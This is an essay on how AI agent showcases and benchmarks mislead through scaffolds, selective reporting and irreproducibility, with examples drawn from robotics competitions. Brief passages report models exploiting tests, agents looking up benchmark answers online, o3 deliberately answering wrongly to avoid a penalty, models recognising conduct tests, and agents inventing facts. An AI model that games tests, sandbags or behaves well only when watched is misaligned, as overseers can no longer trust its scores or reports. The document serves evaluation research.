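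### Preparing an agent to publish an app

Kapoor and colleagues recorded much of the preparation for their iPhone app experiment. They did two dry runs, which exposed bugs in the scaffold but didn't include Apple's submission and review process. Setting up the agent took eight person-hours and about $50. The team configured a virtual Mac that the agent could fully control, set up logging, and created email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts for the agent.

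In the run that counted, the agent took 45 minutes to write the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. People had spent more than ten times as long on the set-up. Apple took ten days to approve the app. Development and submission cost about $25 of the $1,000 total, and most of the rest paid for the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent changed how it checked, which reduced the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

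People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's requirements or flaws in their own set-up. For example, a person had to log in to the developer account because Apple deliberately blocks automated clicks on some security dialogs. Someone also had to restart OpenClaw, the scaffold, after it crashed. Kapoor and colleagues judged the fifth intervention unnecessary. The agent could not find login details it had already received, so a team member suggested using them again. The agent then found a stored key to Apple's system where it should have looked first. The suggestion may have given it the answer or only prompted it to keep looking.

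Whether an intervention matters depends on the claim. A crash in the scaffold has little bearing on whether the model can write and submit an app, but it matters a great deal, as much as forgotten login details, to someone who wants an agent to work unattended for ten days.

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to warn Apple about spam, and a spammer has to do the eight hours of set-up only once. Spread over a thousand apps, that is less than 30 seconds per app. Logins and restarts could recur, so they might limit a spammer more than the set-up would.

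Even this careful account is slightly inconsistent about the scaffold. The main text mentions no changes to OpenClaw's default set-up beyond the prompts and greater access to the Mac, but a footnote describes "minor modifications", including a second agent that checked the first one's work. The team may have added this agent through prompts, but anyone trying to repeat the experiment would want to know whether they did.

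The team documented the preparation but didn't measure its effect. To measure it, they would have had to give an unprepared agent the same task, preferably several times. The dry runs can't be used for that comparison because they never reached Apple's review process.

### When strong elicitation helps

An early warning depends on the best an agent can do, so an evaluator who wants one should prepare the agent as well as possible. The evaluator is looking for the scaffold that gives a particular model its highest score, and doesn't need to know which term in the formula produced that score.

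Budget is part of this effort. On FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two on a fixed budget, according to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026. Across all attempts it reportedly solved five, at a cost of over $220,000. The fixed-budget result is fairer for comparison with another model given the same budget. The total across all attempts is more relevant to what a well-funded user could achieve, but a rival that had received less money and attention could look worse on that measure for that reason alone.

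One evaluator may not think of the best scaffold. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, proposed crowdsourced elicitation, in which an open contest invites outsiders to get the best performance from AI systems. ARC Prize (2026) runs a similar contest, with a $37,500 milestone prize for the best open-source solutions to ARC-AGI-3 submitted by the end of June. The winning entry, from Tufa Labs, used a small open-source model that wrote and ran Python programs to play each game. Because the solutions are public, other people can test whether a different model does better in the same scaffold.

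A contest winner shows that a result is possible, but its score tends to overstate typical performance. If fifty entries are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as on the coding benchmark in the previous section, the winner will on average score about 3.4 points above its own long-run average because it was the luckiest. Organisers can remove this bias by running the winning entry again, but they can't remove the difference in effort between a model that fifty teams worked on and one that two teams tried.

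For someone comparing models, that difference in effort is a confounder, an outside influence that could produce the gap by itself. The usual remedy is to put both models in the same scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that this cancels out any effect the scaffold has equally on every model. The result still depends on which scaffold the evaluator chose, because a scaffold can help one model more than another. OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness was essentially that this uneven effect was large.

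### Exchanging robots, models and scaffolds

Roboticists have long removed part of the confounding by giving every team the same robot. One of RoboCup's football leagues required all teams to use Sony's robot dog, and later a small humanoid. A team in that league could not win through better cameras or motors, as Team Osaka might have, so its advantage had to come from software, preparation or luck.

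The DARPA finals included a less controlled version of the same design, because several teams used Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics. IHMC finished second with it, MIT sixth and WPI-CMU seventh, and the other Atlas teams finished lower. Differences in the condition of each machine might explain these results, though the type of robot can't. Atkeson and colleagues report that the two forearms of their Atlas rarely worked at the same time.

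When all teams use the same robot, their results show how much the teams differ. To learn about the model as well, evaluators of AI agents need to run each of several models in several scaffolds. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. Before this work, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of those models in the same scaffold.

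Most of the leaderboard still uses one scaffold per benchmark, but on two benchmarks the researchers compared a scaffold built for the task with a general one they had written to work across several. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in research papers. If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, the specialised one would win at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time, and at least nine about 7% of the time. Its advantage is therefore clear on the first benchmark but only probable on the second.

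Of two scaffolds for browsing the web, Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so an evaluator who used only one would have favoured one company. To show how much scaffolds affect cost, the researchers compare GPT-5 in SeeAct, which cost $171, with Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse, which cost $1,577 and differed by only two points in accuracy. But the model changes along with the scaffold in that example, so we can't attribute the whole saving to the scaffold.

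The logs also contained cases where preparation distorted test scores. One scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included examples from the benchmark, so the team discarded its results. On another benchmark, the task required agents to leave the answer blank if they could not find it, but the scaffold required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores. Across three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. These obstacles may not have caused every failure, but many failures might have had little to do with the model.

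Agents that explicitly checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This correlation doesn't show that checking caused the success, because an agent may be more likely to reach the checking stage when a task is going well. Even so, the checking agent in the iPhone app experiment might have been more than a minor modification.

In a small test, noise can look like the effect of a scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports one run of three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 53% to 73% across the scaffolds, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 47% to 67%, and GPT-4o from 40% to 67%. If each task's score has a standard deviation of 34 points, as the coding experiment implied, the average over 15 tasks has a standard deviation of about 9 points. The best and worst of four equally good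 scaffolds would then differ by about 18 points on average, close to the 20 to 27 points in this test.

The same scaffold, react, came last for all three models. If the order were random, the same scaffold would come last for all three about 6% of the time. The grid is therefore suggestive evidence against react, but provides little evidence about the other three scaffolds. The study found noise of about 13 points between single trials. It presents its figures as estimates and doesn't claim a statistically significant difference.

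Larger analyses don't always find that scaffolds matter much on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined about 60,000 pass-or-fail safety results. The scaffold alone explained roughly 0.5% of the variation, and its interaction with the benchmark explained 1.5%. Yet the scaffold changed the result by as much as 47.5 points when a DeepSeek model took a test of truthfulness. A one-off evaluation uses a single combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, which could be one of the extreme cases, so a small average effect doesn't show that the scaffold had little effect on that result.

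*Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that, in the benchmarks it analysed, the difficulty of individual tasks explained about 33% of the variation and differences between benchmarks about 26%, while about 24% was unexplained. Models, scaffolds and the other interactions together accounted for the remaining 17% or so. The paper concludes that rankings of bare models are less reliable than they seem when readers credit the model alone with what it and its scaffold achieve together.

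Even with a balanced grid, the noise term can be misleading. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that an agent can finish a run without making a genuine attempt, for instance by running the wrong specialist model. A few such runs can score so badly that they make an otherwise steady agent look erratic. The paper therefore measures how often the agent makes a genuine attempt separately from how much the scores of those attempts vary. A single run isn't enough to estimate either, though its log may show whether the attempt was genuine.

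In these grids, people provide the scaffold, but a model can now write its own. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models build complete scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, try them on five games and revise them twice. Performance across 27 such lineages ranged from zero to nearly the maximum, so an evaluator who saw only one could have formed almost any opinion of the model that built it. A scaffold that performed well could still get worse when its model revised it. When a model builds its own scaffold, that work is part of the ability being tested, so the scaffold's effect should be counted as part of the model's. People still supplied the starting software and the practice games, and they set the limit of two revisions.

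## What goes missing when only successes are shown?

Lehmann and Vahdati reported how all 27 of their scaffold lineages performed, including the ones that scored zero. A company that announces what its agent has achieved rarely reports every attempt. It may have made one attempt or thirty, and readers who see only the success can't tell which. Selecting which results to show can mislead readers even when every published result is true.

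### Four kinds of selection

If an agent attempts a task ten times and the developer shows only the best one, viewers will overestimate how well the agent usually does.

A developer can also select the task, either by trying the agent on several and showing the one it did best, or by choosing one that suits it from the start. Behnke's objection to "proof by video" in *Advancing Robotics Research through Robot Competitions and Challenges* was partly that roboticists often report results for one robot on a task they chose themselves and solved in their own laboratory.

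Selecting the terms means deciding, once the results are known or easy to guess, what counts as success, how much time and help to allow, or which of several measurements to headline. If a weak result has a 20% chance of looking good on any one measure, a developer who can choose among four unrelated measures has a 59% chance of finding at least one that makes it look good.

Finally, the decision whether to publish can distort the record even if each agent is run only once. If twenty companies each give an agent one attempt at the same hard task, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, two will succeed on average. If only the successful companies publish their results, the public will see a success rate of 100%.

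Repeating a published run can reveal that the developer picked a lucky attempt, but not that they picked a task the agent happens to be able to do. An agent that succeeds at random in 10% of attempts will usually fail when someone else tries it. Another agent may always succeed at one task in ten and always fail at the other nine. If its developer shows only the task it can do, every repetition will succeed, and the failures will appear only when someone tries a different task.

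### One success from an unknown number of attempts

An agent that succeeds one time in ten will probably fail a single attempt. If it makes twenty independent attempts in private, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. The developer can then truthfully announce a success even though the agent is unreliable.

How much readers can learn from a success also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose they are unsure whether an agent succeeds 50% or 5% of the time. The table shows the probability of at least one success at each rate. It also shows how strongly an announced success favours the 50% rate, assuming the developer would have announced any success and kept quiet about failures.

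| Possible attempts | At least one success, 5% agent | At least one success, 50% agent | Evidence for the 50% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 75% | 7.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 23% | 97% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 64% | Almost 100% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 50 | 92% | Almost 100% | 1.1 to 1 |

A reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be 91% confident that the agent is the better one if it succeeded on its only attempt, but only 61% confident if there may have been twenty attempts. With fifty attempts, the announced success is almost no evidence of reliability, because either agent would probably have succeeded at least once.

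Readers would have learned much more if the developer had also reported the failures. If the report had shown exactly one success in twenty attempts, the evidence would favour the 5% rate over the 50% rate by nearly 20,000 to 1, because an agent that succeeds half the time almost never fails nineteen times out of twenty. With the failures hidden, the same success slightly favours the better agent.

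A large AI company could easily afford to repeat a long task and show only a success. Fourteen attempts would give the 5% agent a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. They would cost about $280,000 at the C compiler's price, or about $15,000 at the price of Cloudflare's Next.js project. Staff time would be a tighter limit, since fourteen one-week projects would occupy an engineer for more than three months. Neither project's account suggests that anyone selected a success in this way.

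Reporting only the best run also inflates scores. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. On the coding benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, where the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, choosing the best of ten would add about 2.3 points. On a single office task from SaaS-Bench, where partial scores seem to vary by 9 or 10 points, it would add about 15. A developer who quietly keeps the best of three runs gets more than half the gain of keeping the best of ten, because the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Even the best of a hundred averages only 2.5 above it.

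### The best run at RoCKIn

Competitions also select runs. At RoCKIn's 2014 competition in Toulouse, Amigoni and colleagues allowed each team up to five runs of each household task and up to three of each factory task, and the best run determined the winner. A robot that succeeds in 30% of its runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 66% chance in three. A household robot could therefore seem more reliable than an equally reliable factory robot because it had more attempts.

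The event also tested individual abilities. The organisers published only each team's best score from four attempts at recognising objects, and these best scores ranged from 30% to 90%. But they published every valid run of the test on understanding spoken commands. The table shows the share of actions, such as "go" or "put", that the robots from four of the five teams recognised. The fifth team's robot had only one valid run and recognised no actions.

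| Team | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrsusTeam | 76% | 65% | 62% | 71% | 76% | 69% |
| Pumas@Home | – | 46% | 18% | 35% | 46% | 33% |
| b-it-bots@Home | 0% | 11% | 43% | 30% | 43% | 21% |
| Homer@UniKoblenz | 0% | 37% | 34% | – | 37% | 24% |

UrsusTeam came first on both best run and average. But b-it-bots@Home beat Homer@UniKoblenz on their best runs and lost to it on average. The commands became harder over the first three runs and were mixed in the fourth, which Homer@UniKoblenz missed, so we can't tell which of the two robots was better. Scoring teams by their best run rewards inconsistency. The steadiest team's best run was about 8 points above its average, and the most erratic team's was 22 points above.

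Ranking teams by their best run is less misleading than a company's private selection, because everyone knew the rule and the same limit applied to every team. The organisers also counted all 76 runs in the event, including seven in which the robot failed to start. Amigoni and colleagues thought the best-run ranking made sense, but readers who disagree can compare the averages in the last column of the table.

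### Blooper films

Public competitions can also make robots look worse than they are. After the 2015 DARPA finals, DARPA and IEEE Spectrum each released a film of robots falling over. DARPA's film drew 140,000 views in its first month and IEEE Spectrum's drew 1.4 million, according to Atkeson and colleagues. Atkeson and colleagues complained that the public mainly got the message that robots can't do much, are slow and fall down, and they called the films a lost opportunity to show a more balanced picture.

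The same arithmetic applies to failures as to successes. If an event has forty runs and each has a 10% chance of a spectacular fall, four runs will end in one on average, enough for a short film in which every robot falls. Viewers can't tell from the film whether robots fell in 10% or 90% of the runs. They also wouldn't learn that WPI-CMU's robot stayed upright on both days.

Still, the films showed a real weakness. Atkeson and colleagues were surprised by how many robots needed people to pick them up or free them, which would be impossible at many disaster sites. They thought only two of the teams that attempted every task would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, on both days without such help. These were CHIMP's team and their own, WPI-CMU, which had come seventh. Working without such help is a sensible requirement for a rescue robot, but Atkeson and colleagues chose this measure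 after the event, and it put their own team in the top two.

Every run took place in front of an audience, so anyone who doubted the films or the teams could check them against the official results. When a developer makes a series of attempts in private, outsiders have no such record unless the developer publishes one.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Lin, an engineer at the coding software company Cursor, announced in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of AI agents had worked for close to a week on building a web browser "from scratch" and had written over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Truell's post had more than 6 million views.

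Lin's announcement linked to the code but didn't explain how to build the browser or what it had to do for the project to count as a success. Two days later, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the latest 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly. The programmer thought that a browser should at least compile and display a simple page, even if it didn't rival Chrome.

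Three days later, the software developer Willison followed newly added instructions and got a working browser, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's homepage looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own website was legible, with a few faults. He had recently predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and now thought that date might be three years too late.

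Both checks were honest, but each covered only part of the project. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explained that the agents were allowed to commit code with small errors because requiring every commit to compile would have slowed them all down. The project had nearly 30,000 commits. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, so the critic's hundred commits could represent as little as six minutes of work. The critic suspected that the browser had never compiled. Those hundred commits can't show that, although the project's own automatic checks were also failing. Willison's success doesn't show that the announced version worked either, because Cursor had updated the project in the meantime.

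The later accounts also describe the work that came before the week that Cursor announced. Lin had started with a single agent, which lost track of its work and repeatedly declared success too early. Several ways of coordinating many agents then failed. One early version of the browser had a design that could not be extended into a complete browser. Lin and his colleagues rewrote the instructions as they learned what went wrong. Operators could not steer a run once it had started, so Truell's claim about human intervention may well be true of the week-long run. But people intervened a great deal between runs, and Lin does not give the number of runs in either account.

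The first announcement disclosed some failures, such as twenty agents slowing to the speed of two or three when they shared one list of tasks. But it described these as lessons about coordination, and readers could not tell from them how often a whole run produced a usable browser.

The browser was also built "from scratch" only in a loose sense. The agents used existing libraries to draw graphics and arrange text, and adapted another that handles two common methods of page layout. One agent added a ready-made engine for JavaScript, the language that makes many web pages interactive, rather than wait for other agents to finish theirs. Lin blamed his own instructions, which had not said which libraries the agents could use, and a later run had explicit rules about them. JavaScript was switched off when he demonstrated the browser.

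Lin told Willison that he had never intended to make a usable browser, only to study how agents behave when many of them work together. By that standard, a week of steady progress was a success even if the product was poor. The project would have been easier to judge by that standard if the first announcement had stated this aim. Kapoor and colleagues made this point, but an unclear aim also lets a developer choose whichever standard the result happens to meet.

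Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, then guided a single agent for three days and got 20,000 lines of code that displayed web pages. The code used no outside libraries of the kind Cursor's agents had relied on, apart from the operating system's own tools for images and text. This strengthens the claim that agents can build a simple browser, but weakens the impression that it takes thousands of agents and over a million lines of code. However, nobody seems to have compared the two browsers on the same tests, and a person steered the smaller project throughout.

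### Cloudflare's version of Next.js

Cloudflare's announcement contained much more of the information a sceptical reader would want. Faulkner claimed in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that one engineer and an AI model had made vinext, a "drop-in replacement" for Next.js, for about $1,100. Faulkner said it covered 94% of the framework's functions, built websites up to four times as fast as Next.js did, and already had customers.

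Faulkner also wrote that Cloudflare had tried this once before, and that teams at other companies had tried too. This attempt took more than 800 sessions with the model. Some of the model's proposed changes were wrong, and he had to correct it regularly. He thought the project worked because Next.js has thorough documentation and thousands of tests, because an existing tool called Vite could do much of the difficult work, and because models had improved. He thought the result would have been much worse if any one of these had been missing.

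That is an unusually frank admission of task selection, and it means readers should expect similar results only for software with a detailed specification, a large set of tests and a solid foundation. Most software has none of these. Cloudflare mentioned its earlier failure in the announcement as a contrast to the later success, and might never have mentioned it without that success.

The headline figures were more selective than the explanation below them. Next.js took 7.38 seconds to build the test website. The replacement took 4.64 seconds with the current version of Vite (1.6 times as fast) and 1.67 seconds with the upcoming version (4.4 times as fast). The opening paragraph gave only the larger improvement. Both figures came from one website with 33 routes, which Faulkner acknowledged was not representative. He also warned that the software was experimental and less than a week old,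 but The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that this warning was buried in the middle of the announcement.

Security researchers soon found problems that the tests had missed. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes a scan by the company's AI tool that returned 45 possible flaws, 24 of which a researcher confirmed by hand. The tool had rated four of those 24 critical and seven high in severity. Vercel, which develops Next.js, found seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical, according to a post by its chief executive (rauchg). The two lists partly overlap, so adding the totals would count some flaws twice. Hacktron reported that the flaws it submitted were later fixed.

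Both critics had something to gain, since Hacktron sells security testing and Vercel competes with Cloudflare. Hacktron also cautions that many of the 24 flaws share the same cause and that its tool often gets severity wrong, although the researcher agreed with the rating of the four critical flaws. But the two companies found serious flaws independently, which is good evidence that the software was unsafe to use as a direct replacement.

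None of this contradicts the 94% figure. The project had more than 2,000 automated tests, most of which checked whether functions worked as expected. Hacktron notes that the tests sent one request at a time, so they could not catch faults that appear only when several people use a website at once. The developers had chosen success criteria that an agent could meet with insecure software, so the result sounded better than it was even if they hid no failed runs.

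### Who reports failures?

The survey by Kapoor and colleagues gives a rough picture of who publishes what. Four of its ten projects produced a large piece of software: the browser, the compiler, the design tool and the Next.js replacement. Employees of Cursor, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare reported these projects and presented each one mainly as an achievement.

Most of the conspicuous failures appear elsewhere in the survey. The Pokémon agent got stuck during a public stream. The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Its agents invented facts, got stuck in unproductive loops and tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked agents to do three of his own work tasks, including writing an article and moving another from Google Docs to a website, and found persistent problems with formatting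 and made-up information.

Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic ran the Pokémon stream and also reported that its shop lost money. The form of the project probably matters too. A company can't easily withdraw a stream that people are already watching. Ho was asking how close AI was to taking his job, and any answer would have been worth publishing. A failed attempt to build a browser is much less interesting. But ten projects are too few to test this idea, and Kapoor and colleagues chose them partly for their prominence, which is also a form of selection.

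### Private variants and changed terms

Selection also affects controlled benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

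If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. Real variants also differ in quality, and choosing a better one is ordinary product development. Only the part of the winner's lead that comes from luck is misleading. New votes on the chosen variant would remove that part, but only if the developer releases the same variant and the ranking excludes the earlier votes.

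The organisers of a mathematics contest write the problems, which limits a company's ability to choose tasks that suit its model. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company, while the olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's. Official graders are less likely to be generous to a company, but they see only the proofs it submits.

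The mathematician Terence Tao argued at the time that such scores mean little unless we know the test conditions. He imagined a human team whose leader gives the students several days instead of a few hours, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets them use computers and textbooks, or steers them away from unpromising ideas. The leader might also have six students attempt the same problem and submit only the best solution, or withdraw quietly if none is good enough. Tao thought students who would not win even a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold under some of these conditions.

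Tao's example combines selection of the terms, the run and whether to take part. It shows why a score of 35 can represent very different abilities, even when every proof is correct and the graders are strict. It doesn't imply that either company selected results in these ways. Tao said he would not comment on self-reported results unless the method had been disclosed before the competition, which is the idea behind registering an evaluation in advance.

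### When selection does no harm

A success that other people can verify is enough to show that something is possible, however many failures came before it. Cursor's browser displayed Google's homepage on Willison's computer, and it would have done so whether Cursor had made one attempt or fifty. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked is valid even if the model first produced a thousand wrong ones. This is why Kapoor and colleagues can treat a best-case result as an early warning.

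Selection is sometimes part of the agent's ability. If an agent writes a hundred proofs and a program picks out the valid one, anyone with the same program and enough money can do the same. But if an expert has to find the valid proof, a user without that expertise couldn't tell which of the hundred plausible proofs to choose.

This defence depends on a reliable check. Suppose an agent can't do a task at all, but reviewers mistakenly accept one bad result in a hundred. The chance of at least one false success is 1% after one attempt and 63% after a hundred, and a developer who publishes only accepted results will publish the reviewers' mistake. The danger is greater with a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR often caught exploiting its tests, because the highest of many scores may come from the run in which the model cheated most successfully.

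Checking a product also doesn't confirm the account of how an agent made it. Anyone can now compile Cursor's browser, but a working browser doesn't show that nobody intervened during the week it was built. The code's dated change history provides some evidence, and complete logs of every run would provide much more.

Hidden failures also make a success look cheaper than it was. In the iPhone app experiment, Kapoor and colleagues disclosed two dry runs and one full attempt, which succeeded. Developing and submitting the app cost about $25. If nineteen other attempts had failed at the same cost, the published app would have cost about $500. The success would still have shown that an agent can get an app into the store, but a spammer planning to submit thousands of apps would pay twenty times as much for each one published, and Apple would have nineteen failed attempts per success to help it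 notice a pattern.

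## How do software agents differ from robots as things to test?

Software is easy to copy, so a developer can privately run an agent on the same task twenty times. A robotics team would have to run the same machine twenty times and repair it between runs. Differences like this make some lessons from robotics less applicable to AI agents and others more urgent.

### Copies and restarts

Robot tests are hard to repeat even when money is available. The tests depend on physical equipment that is often unique and sensitive to calibration, software versions and surroundings (Ortega, Wiest and colleagues, 2026, *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*). The robot also changes, as MIT's did when it broke an arm at the DARPA finals.

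An evaluator can start a hundred identical copies of an agent at once. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues spread 21,730 runs over hundreds of virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The runs cost less than $2 each on average. One robot running the hour-long DARPA course nonstop would need about two and a half years to complete as many runs.

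Testers can also return a software agent to an earlier point in its run, whereas they can't return a fallen robot to the moment before it lost its balance. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, saves the agent's files and conversation after every turn. Its scaffold forbids programs that keep running in the background, so the files and conversation are enough to continue on a fresh virtual machine. *DeltaBox* (2026) also saves running programs, and can go back to an earlier point within milliseconds or start many copies from it. An evaluator could use such tools to see how differently a run might have ended.

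A restored copy may still behave differently from the original. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system that saves whole browser sessions, but warns that its checks can't guarantee a restored session will behave identically if the agent uses outside services. *Planarian* (2026) tries to restore the state of those services too, but the agent still remembers its failed attempts after a rollback. That memory helps a user who wants the job done, but it means an evaluator shouldn't count the next try as a fresh run, because the agent has had practice.

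Evaluating a software agent in the real world has some of the same limits as testing a robot, because people and institutions can't be copied. Apple took ten days to approve the iPhone app, and running a hundred copies of the agent would not have sped up the review. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Andon Labs has since given a Claude-based agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the job of hiring its staff. Andon Labs could restart Luna from a saved state, but not the employees or the customers.

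Software agents can be copied, so many runs of a sandboxed task can happen in parallel. This weakens the best excuse roboticists have for relying on a few runs. A hundred repetitions of the C compiler project would still be expensive, but in parallel they could finish in two weeks instead of nearly four years.

### Missing rivals

In a competition, the other entrants' results show how hard the course was. Only three robots completed all eight tasks at the DARPA finals, so a team that completed seven had clearly done well. If that team had competed alone, spectators might have thought it had failed an easy task.

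Most showcases have only one entrant. Of the ten projects in the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, only three seem to have run different agents side by side. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon alone, and Cursor's GPT-5.2 agents spent a week building a browser without another model attempting the same task. Readers had to find their own comparisons, such as comparing Claude's play with children's or an agent-built compiler with GCC.

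Behnke's case for competitions gives little support to developers' showcases. These usually have no unfamiliar venue, set date or rival teams, so they are closer to the laboratory videos he criticised.

An evaluator can add a missing rival more easily for an agent than for a robot, by giving another model the same files, scaffold and budget. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed that the network was not easy for every strong model. But a small comparison often can't show which model is best. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) repeatedly asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in written prompts, then ranked the models by how consistent their answers were. Across many random redraws of the set of prompts, the worst model stayed last 99% of the time, but each of the top two kept its place only 68% of the time. The model ranked first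 had usable results for just three prompts.

### Changing tasks and retired models

A software task can become much easier once someone publishes a solution, whereas a staircase is no easier to climb because another robot climbed it last year. Anyone can now download Carlini's compiler, so an agent with internet access could copy from it. Some agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes cybersecurity agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs. If a newer model completes an old task with internet access, this may show only that the answer has become easier to find.

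The model can change too. Most frontier models run on a company's computers, and outsiders can only send requests to them. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without notice. Resellers may also offer versions that store the model's numbers less precisely. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) adds that companies can change the software around a model without researchers seeing it. Setting the temperature to 0 never made runs identical, and Anthropic's newer models now reject any temperature other than the default.

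The company may eventually withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 19 February 2026 as the retirement date of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which began the Pokémon stream about a year earlier and was the first model to run the office shop. Requests to it on Anthropic's own platforms now fail, so outsiders can't repeat either experiment there. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the models' weights (the numbers learned in training) and hopes to make old models available to the public again. It still offers one retired model, Claude Opus 3, to paying subscribers.

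Owners usually keep their robots after production ends, as RoboCup teams did with Sony's robot dogs. But when a company switches off a hosted model, every outside user can lose it on the same day.

Models are retired quickly by the standards of research. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) studied 5,242 biomedical publications that used popular language models. The median time from publication to a model's retirement was 538 days, and 42% of the mentions involved a model that was already retired on publication or due to retire within two years. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's tests, the service Sarkar had used no longer offered four of the eight models tested. Those four had open weights, so someone with the files and enough computing power could still run them.

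The full documentation that Amigoni and colleagues wanted is just as necessary for a hosted model, but it may help others repeat an experiment for only a year or two.

### Practice that outsiders can't see

Anyone watching robot football could see the bar that held the ball against a robot, and the DARPA teams told others about the replica courses they had practised on. A developer may also have trained a model on tasks very similar to the test, but outsiders can't see this by looking at the model, and the developer may not tell them.

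Kapoor and colleagues point out that leading evaluation platforms such as Harbor also support training, so developers could train directly on data from the benchmarks those platforms host.

Long tasks used to offer some protection against training on the test, because an agent that rarely finishes a task gives its developer few successes to reinforce. Developers can train on such tasks more easily if they save runs and restart them partway through. When every attempt at a programming task fails, *SPROUT* has the model read the attempts and their test results, choose promising points in the attempts and continue from there. This requires a program that can check the work, so it would be harder for an open research question.

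Müller's warning about benchmarks therefore applies more strongly to models than to robots. Training on similar tasks isn't cheating in itself, and practising on thousands of programming problems may make a model a better programmer. But an outsider who sees one success can't tell how far the ability extends beyond the practice tasks. Using unpublished research questions, as in the experiment with the two rejected papers, prevents the model from having seen the particular answers in training, but it may still have practised the same kind of work.

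### Agents that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes tell from its instructions and surroundings that someone is testing it, whereas a robot doesn't know that it is in a competition, although its operators do.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that it matters much less if a model recognises a test of ability than if it recognises a test of conduct. A conduct test is supposed to show how a model will behave when nobody is checking, and it can't show this if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. But recognising a test doesn't give a model an ability it lacks. In their essay, they call hiding the test "a lost cause", because each generation of models is better at detecting tests and future agents may read published descriptions of the experiments.

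This argument applies only to successes, because a model that recognises a test may fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues quote an example in which OpenAI's o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and reasoned that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". An evaluator who saw only the wrong answers would have underestimated the model.

Recognising a test can also lead to a false success. An agent that searches for a benchmark's answers has probably guessed that its question comes from a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluation should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success may not survive a small change in the scaffold or the environment. They are answering people who say that "a win is a win" and that finding a shortcut is itself an ability. Kapoor is an author of both papers, and the papers' arguments are compatible if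 "success" means doing the actual task, which a score alone can't establish.

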